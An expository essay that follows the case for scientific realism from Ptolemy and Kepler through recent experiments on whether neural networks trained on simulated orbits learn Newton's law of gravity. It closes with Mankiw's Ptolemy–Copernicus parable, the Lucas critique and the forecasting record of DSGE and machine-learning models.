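Modern realists argue that a theory's success is evidence of its truth. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) traces the argument to the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam. Smart argued that if electrons did not exist, it would be a "cosmic coincidence" that laboratory instruments behave as though they did. Putnam wrote that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science "a miracle".

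Bas van Fraassen, the best-known modern critic of this argument, holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* notes that a true theory will meet this standard, but a false one can too. Van Fraassen argued that science succeeds because theories compete and scientists discard those that fail. Realists reply that this explains why surviving theories fit past tests, but not why some also pass new kinds of tests.

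The strongest objection comes from the history of science. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful but are now considered false. The list began with ancient astronomy and included the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light is a wave in a material called the ether. Laudan claimed that he could name half a dozen such theories for every successful theory that realists consider true. If false theories succeed that often, it does not take a miracle for a false theory to succeed.

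In response, realists agreed to count only successful predictions of facts that a theory had not been designed to fit, and to infer the truth of only the parts of the theory that produced those predictions.

### Why a new prediction might count for more

Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a fact, rather than predicting it, when a theorist adjusts the theory to fit a fact already known. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) traces the dispute over this distinction to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry little weight with scientists.

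The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment that supports Whewell. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, records the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. The two lists and the evidence are identical, but the second person's prediction of the last toss deserves far more trust.

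The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if we had put the odds against this person having a reliable method at a billion billion to one, after 99 successes we should favour a reliable method by about 600 billion to one. The first person's 99 correct entries are no evidence about the next toss.

Critics object that the date of a discovery cannot change what a theory says or how well the facts agree with it. John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was an illusion. He argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and that the extra support comes from those reasons. Data can also strongly support a hypothesis that was built from them. For example, if we draw many tickets at random from an urn, we have good evidence that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share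 we drew.

A common compromise counts a fact as a prediction if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if the fact was already known. Astronomers had known for decades before 1915 that Mercury's perihelion advanced by an unexplained 43″ per century, but Einstein did not build that number into general relativity, so it counts as a prediction. Critics find it odd that this makes the strength of the evidence depend on what was in the theorist's mind. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, therefore rejects novelty as a criterion and instead distinguishes what follows from the theory itself from what someone wrote into it by hand.

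The astronomical cases favour Syrjänen's approach. Asaph Hall could have matched almost any small turning of Mercury's orbit by choosing a different exponent, while Einstein's formula allowed only one amount of turning. Anyone can check this from the two theories without knowing when either was written. The history still matters when the theory alone does not show how much its author adjusted it.

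### Did Ptolemy predict anything new?

Carman and Díez (2015), in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, argue that Ptolemy's theory made several successful new predictions from assumptions that later astronomers did not keep. If they are right, this is a problem even for realists who have made both concessions. It is hard to establish which facts Ptolemy used, because the *Almagest* is not a reliable record of his work. According to Duke, three modern studies conclude that he did not derive his numbers for Venus and Mercury as he describes. He probably knew the values already and adjusted the observations to produce them.

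One of the predictions is that Mars should be brightest in the middle of its backward motion, and it is. An epicycle makes a planet move backwards when it is nearest the Earth if the epicycle turns in the same direction as the deferent, and when it is farthest away if the epicycle turns the other way. Ptolemy chose the same direction because of how the planet's speed changes, and as a result his model has Mars nearest the Earth, and so brightest, halfway through its backward motion.

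It is doubtful that this prediction was new. Gardner, following the historian Olaf Pedersen, says that Ptolemy based his planetary models partly on the observation that planets are brightest when they move backward. Carman and Díez think the historical records show otherwise. The brightening is easy to see, and the sixth-century commentator Simplicius reports that people had already used it to object to earlier theories in which each planet stays at a constant distance from the Earth.

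Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, add a more precise prediction. Because Mars's deferent is off-centre, Mars should be closer to Earth at some oppositions than at others. In Ptolemy's units, its distance at opposition ranges from 60 − 6 − 39.5 = 14.5 to 60 + 6 − 39.5 = 26.5, a ratio of 1.83. The modern ratio is 1.82. They argue that this prediction was certainly new because nobody could detect the difference without a telescope. The change in Mars's apparent width is too small to see without one, but Mars is also four to five times brighter at the closest oppositions than at the most distant. An ancient observer could have noticed this, since Mars far outshines Sirius, the brightest star, at the closest oppositions and is slightly fainter than Sirius at the most distant. But nothing suggests that Ptolemy used the difference in brightness,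 so the distance ratio is the best candidate for a real prediction.

The other candidates are weaker. Carman (2008), in *Otros dos casos (no tan raros)*, considers Ptolemy's rule that an outer planet's circuits and retrograde motions add up to the number of years elapsed. The rule also holds for planets Ptolemy didn't know about, such as Uranus, which makes one circuit and 83 retrograde motions in 84 years. But the Babylonians already knew this regularity, and Ptolemy built it into his theory.

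Carman's second case is the Moon's greatest distance. In his model's units, Ptolemy had 65.25 for the greatest distance and 40.42 for the distance on 1 October 135. To find the actual distance on that date, he compared the direction in which he saw the Moon with the direction his model gave as seen from the Earth's centre. The difference implied a distance of 39.75 Earth radii. One unit was therefore about 59/60 of an Earth radius, and the greatest distance was 65.25 × 59/60 = 64.2 Earth radii. This is almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled. The Moon was really about 60 Earth radii away that evening, and his model made its distance vary far too much. This looks like the miracle that realists say should not happen, but Carman cites the historian Gerald Toomer's simpler explanation that Hipparchus had already found a good value for the Moon's distance and Ptolemy adjusted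 his data to reach it.

*Un caso muy raro* (Carman 2007) discusses several calculations that agreed with one another. Aristarchus estimated the angle between the Sun and Moon at half Moon as 87°, which put the Sun 18 to 20 times as far away as the Moon. Ptolemy's calculation from eclipses gave a ratio of 18.9 (1,210 ÷ 64.2), and his nested spheres left room for the Sun at nearly the same distance. The true ratio is about 390, so several calculations can agree on a wrong answer. These were less independent than they seem, though, because the eclipse calculation and the nested spheres both relied on the same distance for the Moon.

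### What Kepler kept

Realists' second concession was to claim truth only for the parts of a theory needed to derive its successful predictions. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, imagines a version of Newton's theory in which a demigod inside each body pulls on the demigods in all the others with a force proportional to 1/r². This version would make all of Newton's predictions, but their success would support only the law of force, because the predictions don't depend on the demigods. Real cases can look similar. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light kept the equations of Augustin Fresnel's earlier wave theory, and physicists later dropped the ether in which Fresnel's waves were supposed to travel.

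This version of realism can be tested against history. If the parts of a theory that produce its successful predictions are true, better successor theories should keep them. Realists have to identify those parts without hindsight, because otherwise they could pick whatever survived.

Díez and colleagues apply the test to Mars by turning Kepler's theory into Ptolemy's one change at a time:

1. Replace the area law with an equant at the empty focus.
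2. Replace Mars's ellipse with a circle.
3. Make the same two changes to the Earth's orbit.
4. Hold the Earth still and let the Sun carry Mars's orbit round it, as in Tycho's system.
5. Redraw the same motion as an epicycle on a deferent.
6. Give the epicycle a single centre. Since it represents the Earth's orbit, it should have an off-centre equant of its own, but Ptolemy worked from the mean Sun and missed this.

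Steps 4 and 5 don't change the predictions, and the other steps change them only a little. The sequence explains why Ptolemy's theory worked and how large its errors were.

The authors then ask how much of Ptolemy's theory survives in Kepler's. They count Mars's average speed round its main circle and the distance from the Earth to the centre of that circle. They exclude the epicycle's speed and relative size because those numbers, though still present in Kepler's theory, describe the Earth there rather than Mars. The surviving parts are not enough to produce the predictions, so the authors conclude that a false theory's success can be explained even though the parts that produced it did not survive. They call the case a strong apparent anomaly for this kind of realism.

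One reply is that both theories give nearly the same relative positions for the Earth, Mars and the Sun. Díez and colleagues reject this reply, arguing that the observations already imply these positions, so any later theory that made the same predictions would have to keep them.

The step from predictive success to truth is the weakest in the paper's argument, because the observations give only directions. Kepler's vicarious hypothesis gave the right directions from the Sun to Mars but the wrong distances, and Ptolemy's lunar theory had the same kind of error. The paper's own example of an epicycle that turns the other way gives Mars retrograde motion, but with the distances reversed.

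Ptolemy's model therefore implied that Mars's distance from the Earth varies in a particular pattern, an implication that could have been false. Ignoring the offsets, the model puts Mars 99.5 ÷ 20.5 = 4.9 times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest, and the modern figure is 4.8. Kepler kept this pattern almost unchanged. It concerns the same two bodies in both theories. Combined with the directions, it gives Mars's path relative to the Earth, which is all that a forecast of longitude needs. We can also identify this path without hindsight, since Ptolemy himself treated different sets of circles as interchangeable when they gave the same path.

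Realists can therefore answer the Ptolemaic case, but they can defend only a small part of the theory as true. That part does not cover whether the Earth moves, whether epicycles exist or what drives the planets. Díez and colleagues are right that later astronomy did not keep Ptolemy's explanation of the motions.

### Which claims does success support?

A successful prediction supports a claim if it would probably have failed without that claim, and more precise predictions give stronger support. One theory predicted the electron's magnetic strength as 1,159,652,359 in certain units, and experiments gave 1,159,652,410. Alai cites an estimate that a false theory would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of coming so close. Vague predictions are much easier to get right by luck. If 100 false theories each have a 1% chance of a lucky success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

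Lyons (2016), *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, lists false theories that made successful predictions, but some of those successes were likely by chance or only approximate. Kepler predicted that the Sun rotates because he thought its rotation pushed the planets round. Observers of sunspots confirmed the rotation within a few years, though the push does not exist. The prediction had only two possible outcomes, so a false theory had a fair chance of being right. In 1801 Johann von Soldner assumed that light consists of particles with mass and predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight. Starlight does bend, but by twice as much as he calculated.

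Lyons also counts simplifications as false assumptions. To derive relativity's small corrections to Newton, Karl Schwarzschild treated the Sun as a perfect sphere that does not rotate. The real Sun is slightly flattened, but this turns Mercury's orbit by only about 0.03″ a century, compared with the 43″ that relativity explains. The calculation requires only that the Sun be close enough to a sphere, which is true.

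Predictive success also supports only part of a theory. The accuracy of Ptolemy's lunar longitudes was good evidence about the Moon's direction but not its distance. Newton's law had a much stronger record, with the planets, the Moon and comets, which was good evidence for the strength of gravity at those distances and speeds, but not for the claim that gravity acts instantly across empty space. General relativity kept Newton's account of gravity's strength as an approximation and dropped instantaneous action. Newton made a similar distinction in the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), where he wrote that gravity really exists and follows his law, but that he had not been able to discover its cause and would not invent one.

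## Can a model predict orbits almost perfectly without the law of gravity?

Kepler came close with tables that usually put the planets within a few arcminutes of their true places, although his idea of the force that moved them was wrong. Since 2025, researchers have been able to study such cases experimentally with neural networks trained to predict orbits. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples.

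### Ten million simulated solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters, and each system had one star and up to ten planets. They trained it to predict the next position in a list of positions spaced a week or six months apart, without giving it any masses, speeds or forces.

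The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1. For forecasts 100 steps ahead, the model's mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

This is not very precise by an astronomer's standard. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 steps, each about 2 million km wide, spanning 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At Mars's distance, rounding one coordinate can shift the planet's direction from the Sun by up to 16′, twice the error that made Kepler give up circular orbits.

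In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits about equally well, but that Newton contributed ideas that carried over to new tasks. The researchers therefore tested their network on a new task.

### Asking for the force

A few examples don't determine the answer in every other case, so if researchers retrain a network on a few examples of a new quantity, its predictions for other cases are evidence of what it relies on. Newton's laws predict orbits from only the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the state of the system. A network that relied on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states.

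Vafa and colleagues made up 100 quantities that can be calculated from an orbit's state and retrained the network on 100 examples of each. The retrained network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Next, they retrained the network to predict the force of gravity. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points along each planet's orbit, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger test, they retrained it to predict the force's strength using 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They then used a computer search to look for a short formula that matched the network's answers.

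Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of answers. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance, and none contained the distance and both masses.

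For comparison, the researchers built a much simpler model and gave it the true state. For each new case, it looked up the two most similar cases in the retraining data and based its answer on their forces. The same search on this model's answers produced Newton's law all five times. The retraining data was therefore enough to recover the law from a model that had the right variables.

The researchers also gave three large language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining points were poor, but today's models are much stronger.

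### How much does the failure show?

The five formulas are not good evidence that the network contains five laws. Vafa and colleagues drew all five samples from one network's outputs on one test set. The formulas probably differ because no short formula describes those outputs, so the search fitted patterns specific to each sample.

One could also object that a planet's mass hardly affects its path, so nobody could work out the mass from its positions. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the retraining data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths around their shared centre of mass do reveal the masses. The search then gave m₁/exp(r), which decreases with distance but omits one of the masses. Doubling the distance always divides Newton's force by four, but it divides this one by more the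 farther out the planet starts.

The training data are a more serious limitation. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another because they are small, and it calculated every orbit from the ellipse and the area law. A network could therefore predict these orbits perfectly by fitting ellipses, without working out any forces. The experiment shows that accurate orbit prediction does not require the law of gravity, but not that such a network would fail to learn the law if its training task required it.

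Kepler's ellipse does contain the force in a hidden form. If a is the planet's mean distance from the star and T its period, its acceleration is

4π²a³ / (T²r²)

Newton could derive this because he had laws connecting force with motion. Kepler had no such laws, and neither would a network that had learned only to continue ellipses.

### A hundred positions or two

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified a more basic fault in the first network. The network stored each of the 7,000 coordinate steps as a separate list of 768 initially random numbers, so it had to learn from examples which steps were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout, a weighted sum of the stored numbers, recovered the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

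Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a star of fixed mass, and used continuous coordinates instead of rounded ones. Vafa and colleagues had found continuous coordinates worse. The reason seems to be that each forecast becomes an input to the next, so small errors grow until the simulated planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the positions during training so that the network learned to forecast well from imperfect inputs. Continuous coordinates then gave better forecasts than rounded ones for every amount of training data they tried.

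They then varied how many past positions the network could use and looked for two sets of quantities inside it. The first was the strength and direction of the force, and the second described the ellipse by its length, width and a vector giving its orientation and eccentricity. The table shows the R² of the best linear readout for each set.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse | Long forecasts |
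|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |

The short window matters because Newton's laws describe how velocity changes from moment to moment. The last two positions give the planet's recent velocity, and only the acceleration is missing:

next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, in a circular orbit of radius 1 in the simulation's units, the planet's speed and acceleration are also 1. With a time step of 0.2, the last term is 0.04. A forecast without this term misses the planet's next position by 4% of the orbit's radius, and a forecast with it misses by about 0.01%. A network given only two positions can therefore greatly reduce its error by calculating the force. Each simulated record of 100 positions covers at least one full orbit, so a network with the long window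 can fit an ellipse and continue it.

The network that represented the force more exactly made worse long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. When the velocity and acceleration are calculated from only two positions, any error in those positions carries over into them, while a fit to many positions averages the errors out.

The readouts show that a quantity can easily be extracted from the network, but not that the network uses it to forecast, and researchers must decide in advance which quantities to look for. The star's mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The short-window network had learned the force around one star, but the experiment did not test whether it had learned how force depends on mass.

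In the commentary *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, lead researcher Liu concludes more broadly that many different internal models can perform equally well when the training task is narrow. Continuing an ellipse works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, so training on more varied kinds of motion should favour Newton's approach.

### Did retraining erase the answer?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the retraining test. They repeated Vafa and colleagues' experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout of the force. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout from the positions alone. When they retrained the whole network, as in the original test, the correlation was 0.05.

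They blame the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the Sun's mass. Retraining on these data weakened the parts of the network that tracked speed and distance and left the parts that tracked mass. Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. One network predicted a simulated supernova badly but still got a fairly good score for the supernova's energy after retraining (a correlation of 0.71), because it had learned the answer from the retraining examples.

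The objection is right that a poor score after retraining does not prove that the information was missing, but this does not mean that the network had learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that many quantities can be read out of a network that makes no use of them. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted adds 1/r² to a leftover term containing the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. Narrow data are also unlikely to explain the result of the larger force test, because Vafa and colleagues describe its stars as ranging from half to five times the Sun's mass. People also often retrain a predictor for a new task, and they cannot benefit from what the network had learned if retraining destroys it.

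Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that understanding comes in degrees, and that networks often have a real but fragmented kind, which is reliable in some areas but not unified by a few principles. That description fits a network from which forces can be read out well but which cannot be adapted to calculate them.

The latest follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), supports the original finding. The researchers trained a network of about the same size on 100,000 two-body orbits, a hundredth as many as in the original experiment. They then retrained it with 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The average was 0.337, equivalent to an angle of about 70°. This is a poor result, because the true force always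 points at the star, whose position was in the data.

The best of the other versions scored 0.544, or about 57°. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained on a task about how each body moves from one step to the next. These force results come from a single training run of each version.

Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts did not always obey physical laws more closely. Adding a component that calculates each body's next move from the relative positions and motions of the bodies cut the squared error of the forecast positions by more than two thirds, but the planets' angular momentum drifted further from its starting value (0.61 against 0.45 on their scale). For a planet and a star, constant angular momentum amounts to Kepler's area law, so the more accurate network violated that law more.

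Neural networks can recover the law of gravity if their design already contains much of the physics. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes networks that model a force between each pair of bodies. A formula search can then extract a readable force law for the solar system from these networks. Vafa and colleagues note that one such network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find the form of the force.

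### What the experiments add to the history

The Alfonsine and Prutenic Tables differed in age, parameters and underlying geometry, and no one can go back and change only one of these to test its effect. Liu and colleagues kept the kind of data and the training method the same and changed only the number of past positions given to the network, and its internal model shifted from ellipses towards forces. Which model it learned depended on what helped it forecast from the information it had. The orbits were the same in both cases, so the shift gives no evidence about which description is more fundamental.

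The experiments also show why accuracy on the original task is a poor way to tell such models apart. Testing forces exposed the first network's weakness, much as checking distances had exposed the weakness of Kepler's vicarious hypothesis, which gave Mars's longitudes correctly. Kepler could read his model's distances directly from its geometry, but a network has no written theory, so researchers have to infer its internal model from readouts or retraining. Here the two methods gave opposite answers.

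None of the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, or Christou and colleagues included planets disturbing one another's orbits, the case that best distinguishes Kepler's laws from Newton's. The network that fitted ellipses was the most accurate in simulations where the orbits were exact ellipses. A forecast that only continued each planet's ellipse would miss the 900-year oscillation of Jupiter and Saturn, which a network that calculated forces might predict better.

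## Should forecasters keep the accurate model while researchers pursue the promising one?

The network that forecast simple orbits best had learned to continue ellipses, and the one that came closer to the law of force forecast them less accurately. Economists have faced a similar choice for decades, and one compared it to choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus.

### Mankiw's parable

In *A Quick Refresher Course in Macroeconomics* (1990), the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw set out to explain why economists in business and government had adopted so little of the previous twenty years' research. They still forecast with the kind of large model that dominated the 1960s, with hundreds of equations fitted to past data, while academics had moved on to theories that start from the decisions of individual households and firms.

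Mankiw compared the new economic theories to Copernicus's system, which he described as more elegant and promising than Ptolemy's but, for many years, worse at predicting the planets' positions. In his view, an academic astronomer of the time should therefore have worked on improving Copernicus's system, while an applied astronomer should have kept using Ptolemy's, because it would have been "foolhardy" to navigate a ship by the less accurate one. He likewise expected the new economics to have little practical use in the near future but to transform economic policy in the long run.

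He also argued that if the new theories had helped forecasters, someone would have profited by adopting them. This is a fair reason to think the theories were not yet useful, but it does not show that the old models forecast well.

Mankiw said that he was no historian of science and "cannot vouch for" the story's accuracy. He had told it more boldly in *Recent Developments in Macroeconomics* (1987), where he called Ptolemy's system "clearly superior" for prediction and described a "complete separation" of academic and applied astronomers as the ideal. By 1990 he was calling the separation "functional" instead.

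### What the users of the tables did

Inference quotes the parable and calls the claim about Ptolemy surprising. Tycho's notebooks show that the Copernican tables usually gave more accurate longitudes for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so an applied astronomer who kept the old tables would have made worse forecasts for those planets.

Mankiw's navigator is a slightly better example, though for a different reason. Sailors of the time found their latitude mainly from the height of the Sun at noon or of the pole star, and made little use of the planets. The older tables were more accurate for the Sun, with a typical error of 9′ in its longitude against 17′ for the newer ones. An error in the Sun's longitude causes an error in latitude at most 0.4 times as large, near the equinoxes. The older tables would therefore have put a ship about 4 nautical miles out and the newer ones about 7, a small difference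 that has nothing to do with which body is at the centre.

Astronomers divided the work differently. Most soon switched to the newer tables but still believed that the Earth was at rest.

Copernicus's system changed little for half a century, and it became accurate only after Kepler dropped the circles and steady motions that Copernicus had defended more strictly than Ptolemy had. The parable overlooks this when it implies that academics made the system accurate by refining it. It is still partly right, because Kepler kept the Sun-centred arrangement and it guided his search. Hindsight is a more serious problem. We know that Copernicus's idea led to a better theory, but the planet Vulcan also looked promising in 1859, and it does not exist. An economist in 1990 could not tell whether the new theories were more like Copernicus's idea or more like Vulcan.

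### When the advice is sound

Having forecasters keep the accurate model while researchers pursue the promising one can be good advice, even if the example used to support it is poor. Official planetary tables relied on Newtonian theory until 1984, decades after physicists had a more correct theory of gravity, and their users lost almost nothing. Three features of the case made this work.

The planets' masses and orbits change so slowly that tables from about 1900 were still usable eighty years later. But a model fitted to past data can become inaccurate if the system it describes starts to behave differently.

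The task was also narrow. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon gave good longitudes but badly wrong distances, so it was safe to use only for longitudes. Someone who keeps a less correct model has to remember which predictions it was tested on.

Finally, astronomers could see when the tables went wrong, because they knew how accurate their observations were. Economists find this harder. Mankiw thinks that if economists had been sure of the theory behind their large models, they would have blamed the models' failures in the 1970s on the rise in oil prices and a few unusually large errors. If the models had forecast well, he thinks hardly anyone would have cared that the theory was weak. In his view, economists lost faith in the models only because the forecasts and the theory failed at the same time.

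### How using a relation can break it

People, unlike planets, respond to what forecasters and governments do. The standard example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists drew similar curves for price inflation, and it seemed that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. According to Mankiw's *The Macroeconomist as Scientist and Engineer* (2006), Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow warned in 1960 that the long-run trade-off might differ from the short-run one, but later economists forgot the warning.

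In 1968 Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the relation between inflation and unemployment would break down if governments tried to exploit it. In the long run, unemployment depends on things like how many people want work, how many workers firms need and how long workers and firms take to find each other. Average inflation changes none of these. Inflation lowers unemployment only while it surprises people. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for higher wages and the effect disappears.

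Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, really follows

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades inflation has moved between 0% and 4% without any pattern, and people have sensibly expected 2%. An economist who plots the data finds every point on the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

This line forecasts perfectly because expected inflation never changes, so the 7 already includes its effect. The government then uses the line to predict that 6% inflation would keep unemployment at 4%, and tries it. From then on, people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's.

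| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast by the line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The forecast for year 2 is exactly right, so the policy looks like a success. In year 3 unemployment returns to 6%, with inflation three times as high as before. The government can get back to 4% unemployment only by surprising people again, and returning to 2% inflation causes a year of 10% unemployment. More data from the old period would not have helped the economist, because the line and the true formula give the same numbers as long as people expect 2% inflation.

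Robert Lucas generalised the argument in 1976. Households' spending and firms' investment depend on their expectations, which the large models represented with proxies fitted to past data. Most policy changes alter how people form expectations, so the fitted equations would shift just when a government relied on them. Lucas concluded that economists should not use these models to compare policies, an argument known as the Lucas critique.

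Defenders of the models replied that careful users already knew this, and that Lucas was right in principle but the effect was small in practice. The effect can be small when the policy change is small. If the government in the example had chosen 3% inflation, which is inside the old range, the line would have forecast 5.5% unemployment and the lasting rate would have been 6%, an error of half a point. At 6% inflation the lasting error is 2 points. In the 1970s inflation did rise without a permanent fall in unemployment, as Friedman and Phelps had predicted, but the decade is not a clean test because oil prices also pushed inflation up.

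People may also react before a policy starts. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace pointed out in 1975 that if everyone understands the government's rule, expected inflation is already 6% in year 2 and unemployment never falls. Two years later, Stanley Fischer showed that this result depends on wages adjusting immediately, and that policy can still work if they don't.

In the 1987 paper, Mankiw gives a simple example in which people predict what the policy maker will do. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by *a* points, and the central bank's payoff is output minus β times the square of inflation. Once people have formed their expectations, the bank does best by choosing inflation of *a*/(2β), which is 5% when *a* = 1 and β = 0.1. People can work this out, so they expect 5%, and the country gets the inflation without any extra output. If the bank promises zero inflation, nobody believes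 it, because the bank would gain by breaking the promise.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Friedman's argument of 1968 is hard to reconcile with his best-known essay on method, *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). There he argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. Every theory leaves something out, he reasoned, so its assumptions are never literally true, and only its predictions can show whether they are close enough. In one of his examples, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, although no player does. Similarly, we can assume that firms calculate how to make the most profit, because firms that fall far short of the maximum tend to go out of business.

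Ptolemy's astronomers could have used the same defence for their longitudes. The strongest criticism of it, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman made in 1992, concerns untested predictions. Hausman compared a theory to a used car. A buyer who knew how the car would perform on every future trip would have no reason to look at the engine. Real buyers know only how it has run so far, so the engine's condition is evidence about future trips. A model's record likewise covers only past conditions, and its assumptions are often the best available evidence about how it will do in new ones.

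A follower of Friedman could answer that a claim about the effects of a policy is also a prediction, and that the Phillips curve failed this test. This is correct, but governments get the result only after they have tried the policy. Friedman and Phelps reached the right answer beforehand by asking why people's behaviour had produced the curve, which meant examining its assumptions. The forecasting record still matters, though, because a model with realistic assumptions can have the wrong numbers.

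### How well do the new models forecast?

In 1979 Lucas and Sargent hoped that models built on individual decisions would be ready for practical use in ten years "if we get lucky". Mankiw looked for signs of such use in 2006 and found almost none. The President's Council of Economic Advisers, which he had chaired, still used a descendant of the 1960s models. He wrote that, for practical purposes, the research of the past several decades looked like "an unfortunate wrong turn".

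Central banks have since widely adopted models of the new type, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In these models, households and firms plan ahead, their decisions together determine prices and output, and random shocks disturb the result. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers*, Edge and Gürkaynak found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and growth very poorly, but that statistical models and expert judgement did just as badly.

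*The New York Fed DSGE Model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model had actually produced since 2011 with those of professional forecasters. Before Covid, the model was about as accurate for output growth and slightly less accurate for inflation, even though the professionals usually had an extra quarter of data. From late 2020, errors at least doubled for both, except at very short horizons, and the model fell well behind on inflation. In June 2022 it forecast a fall in economic activity that did not happen. Liberty Street Economics' *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast* (2026) still describes the model's forecasts as "only an input" to the bank's forecasting.

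Purely statistical methods are hard to beat in calm periods. In *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area*, Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel compared eleven DSGE models with two statistical ones. Simple models did well in stable times and at short horizons, while richer DSGE models improved forecasts in recessions. No model was best throughout. For monthly inflation, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) found that repeating the latest figure works surprisingly well.

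Statistical methods also depend on the future resembling the past. *LGB+* (2026) tested several machine-learning methods on US unemployment. These methods look for patterns in past data without a theory of behaviour. The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of a simple benchmark that extrapolates from recent values, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark. The earlier period is 2007 to 2019 and the later one is 2022 to early 2025.

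| Method | 1 quarter ahead, before Covid | 4 quarters ahead, before Covid | 1 quarter ahead, after Covid | 4 quarters ahead, after Covid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Boosted trees (LGB) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| LGB+ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.29 | 1.30 | 3.11 | 2.00 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Pretrained network (TPFN) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
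| Professional forecasters | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.49 |

Five of the six machine-learning methods beat the benchmark at both horizons before Covid, but five of the six lost to it at each horizon afterwards. The professional forecasters, who can use judgement, had half the benchmark's error a year ahead. That figure somewhat overstates their skill, because the benchmark had become much worse.

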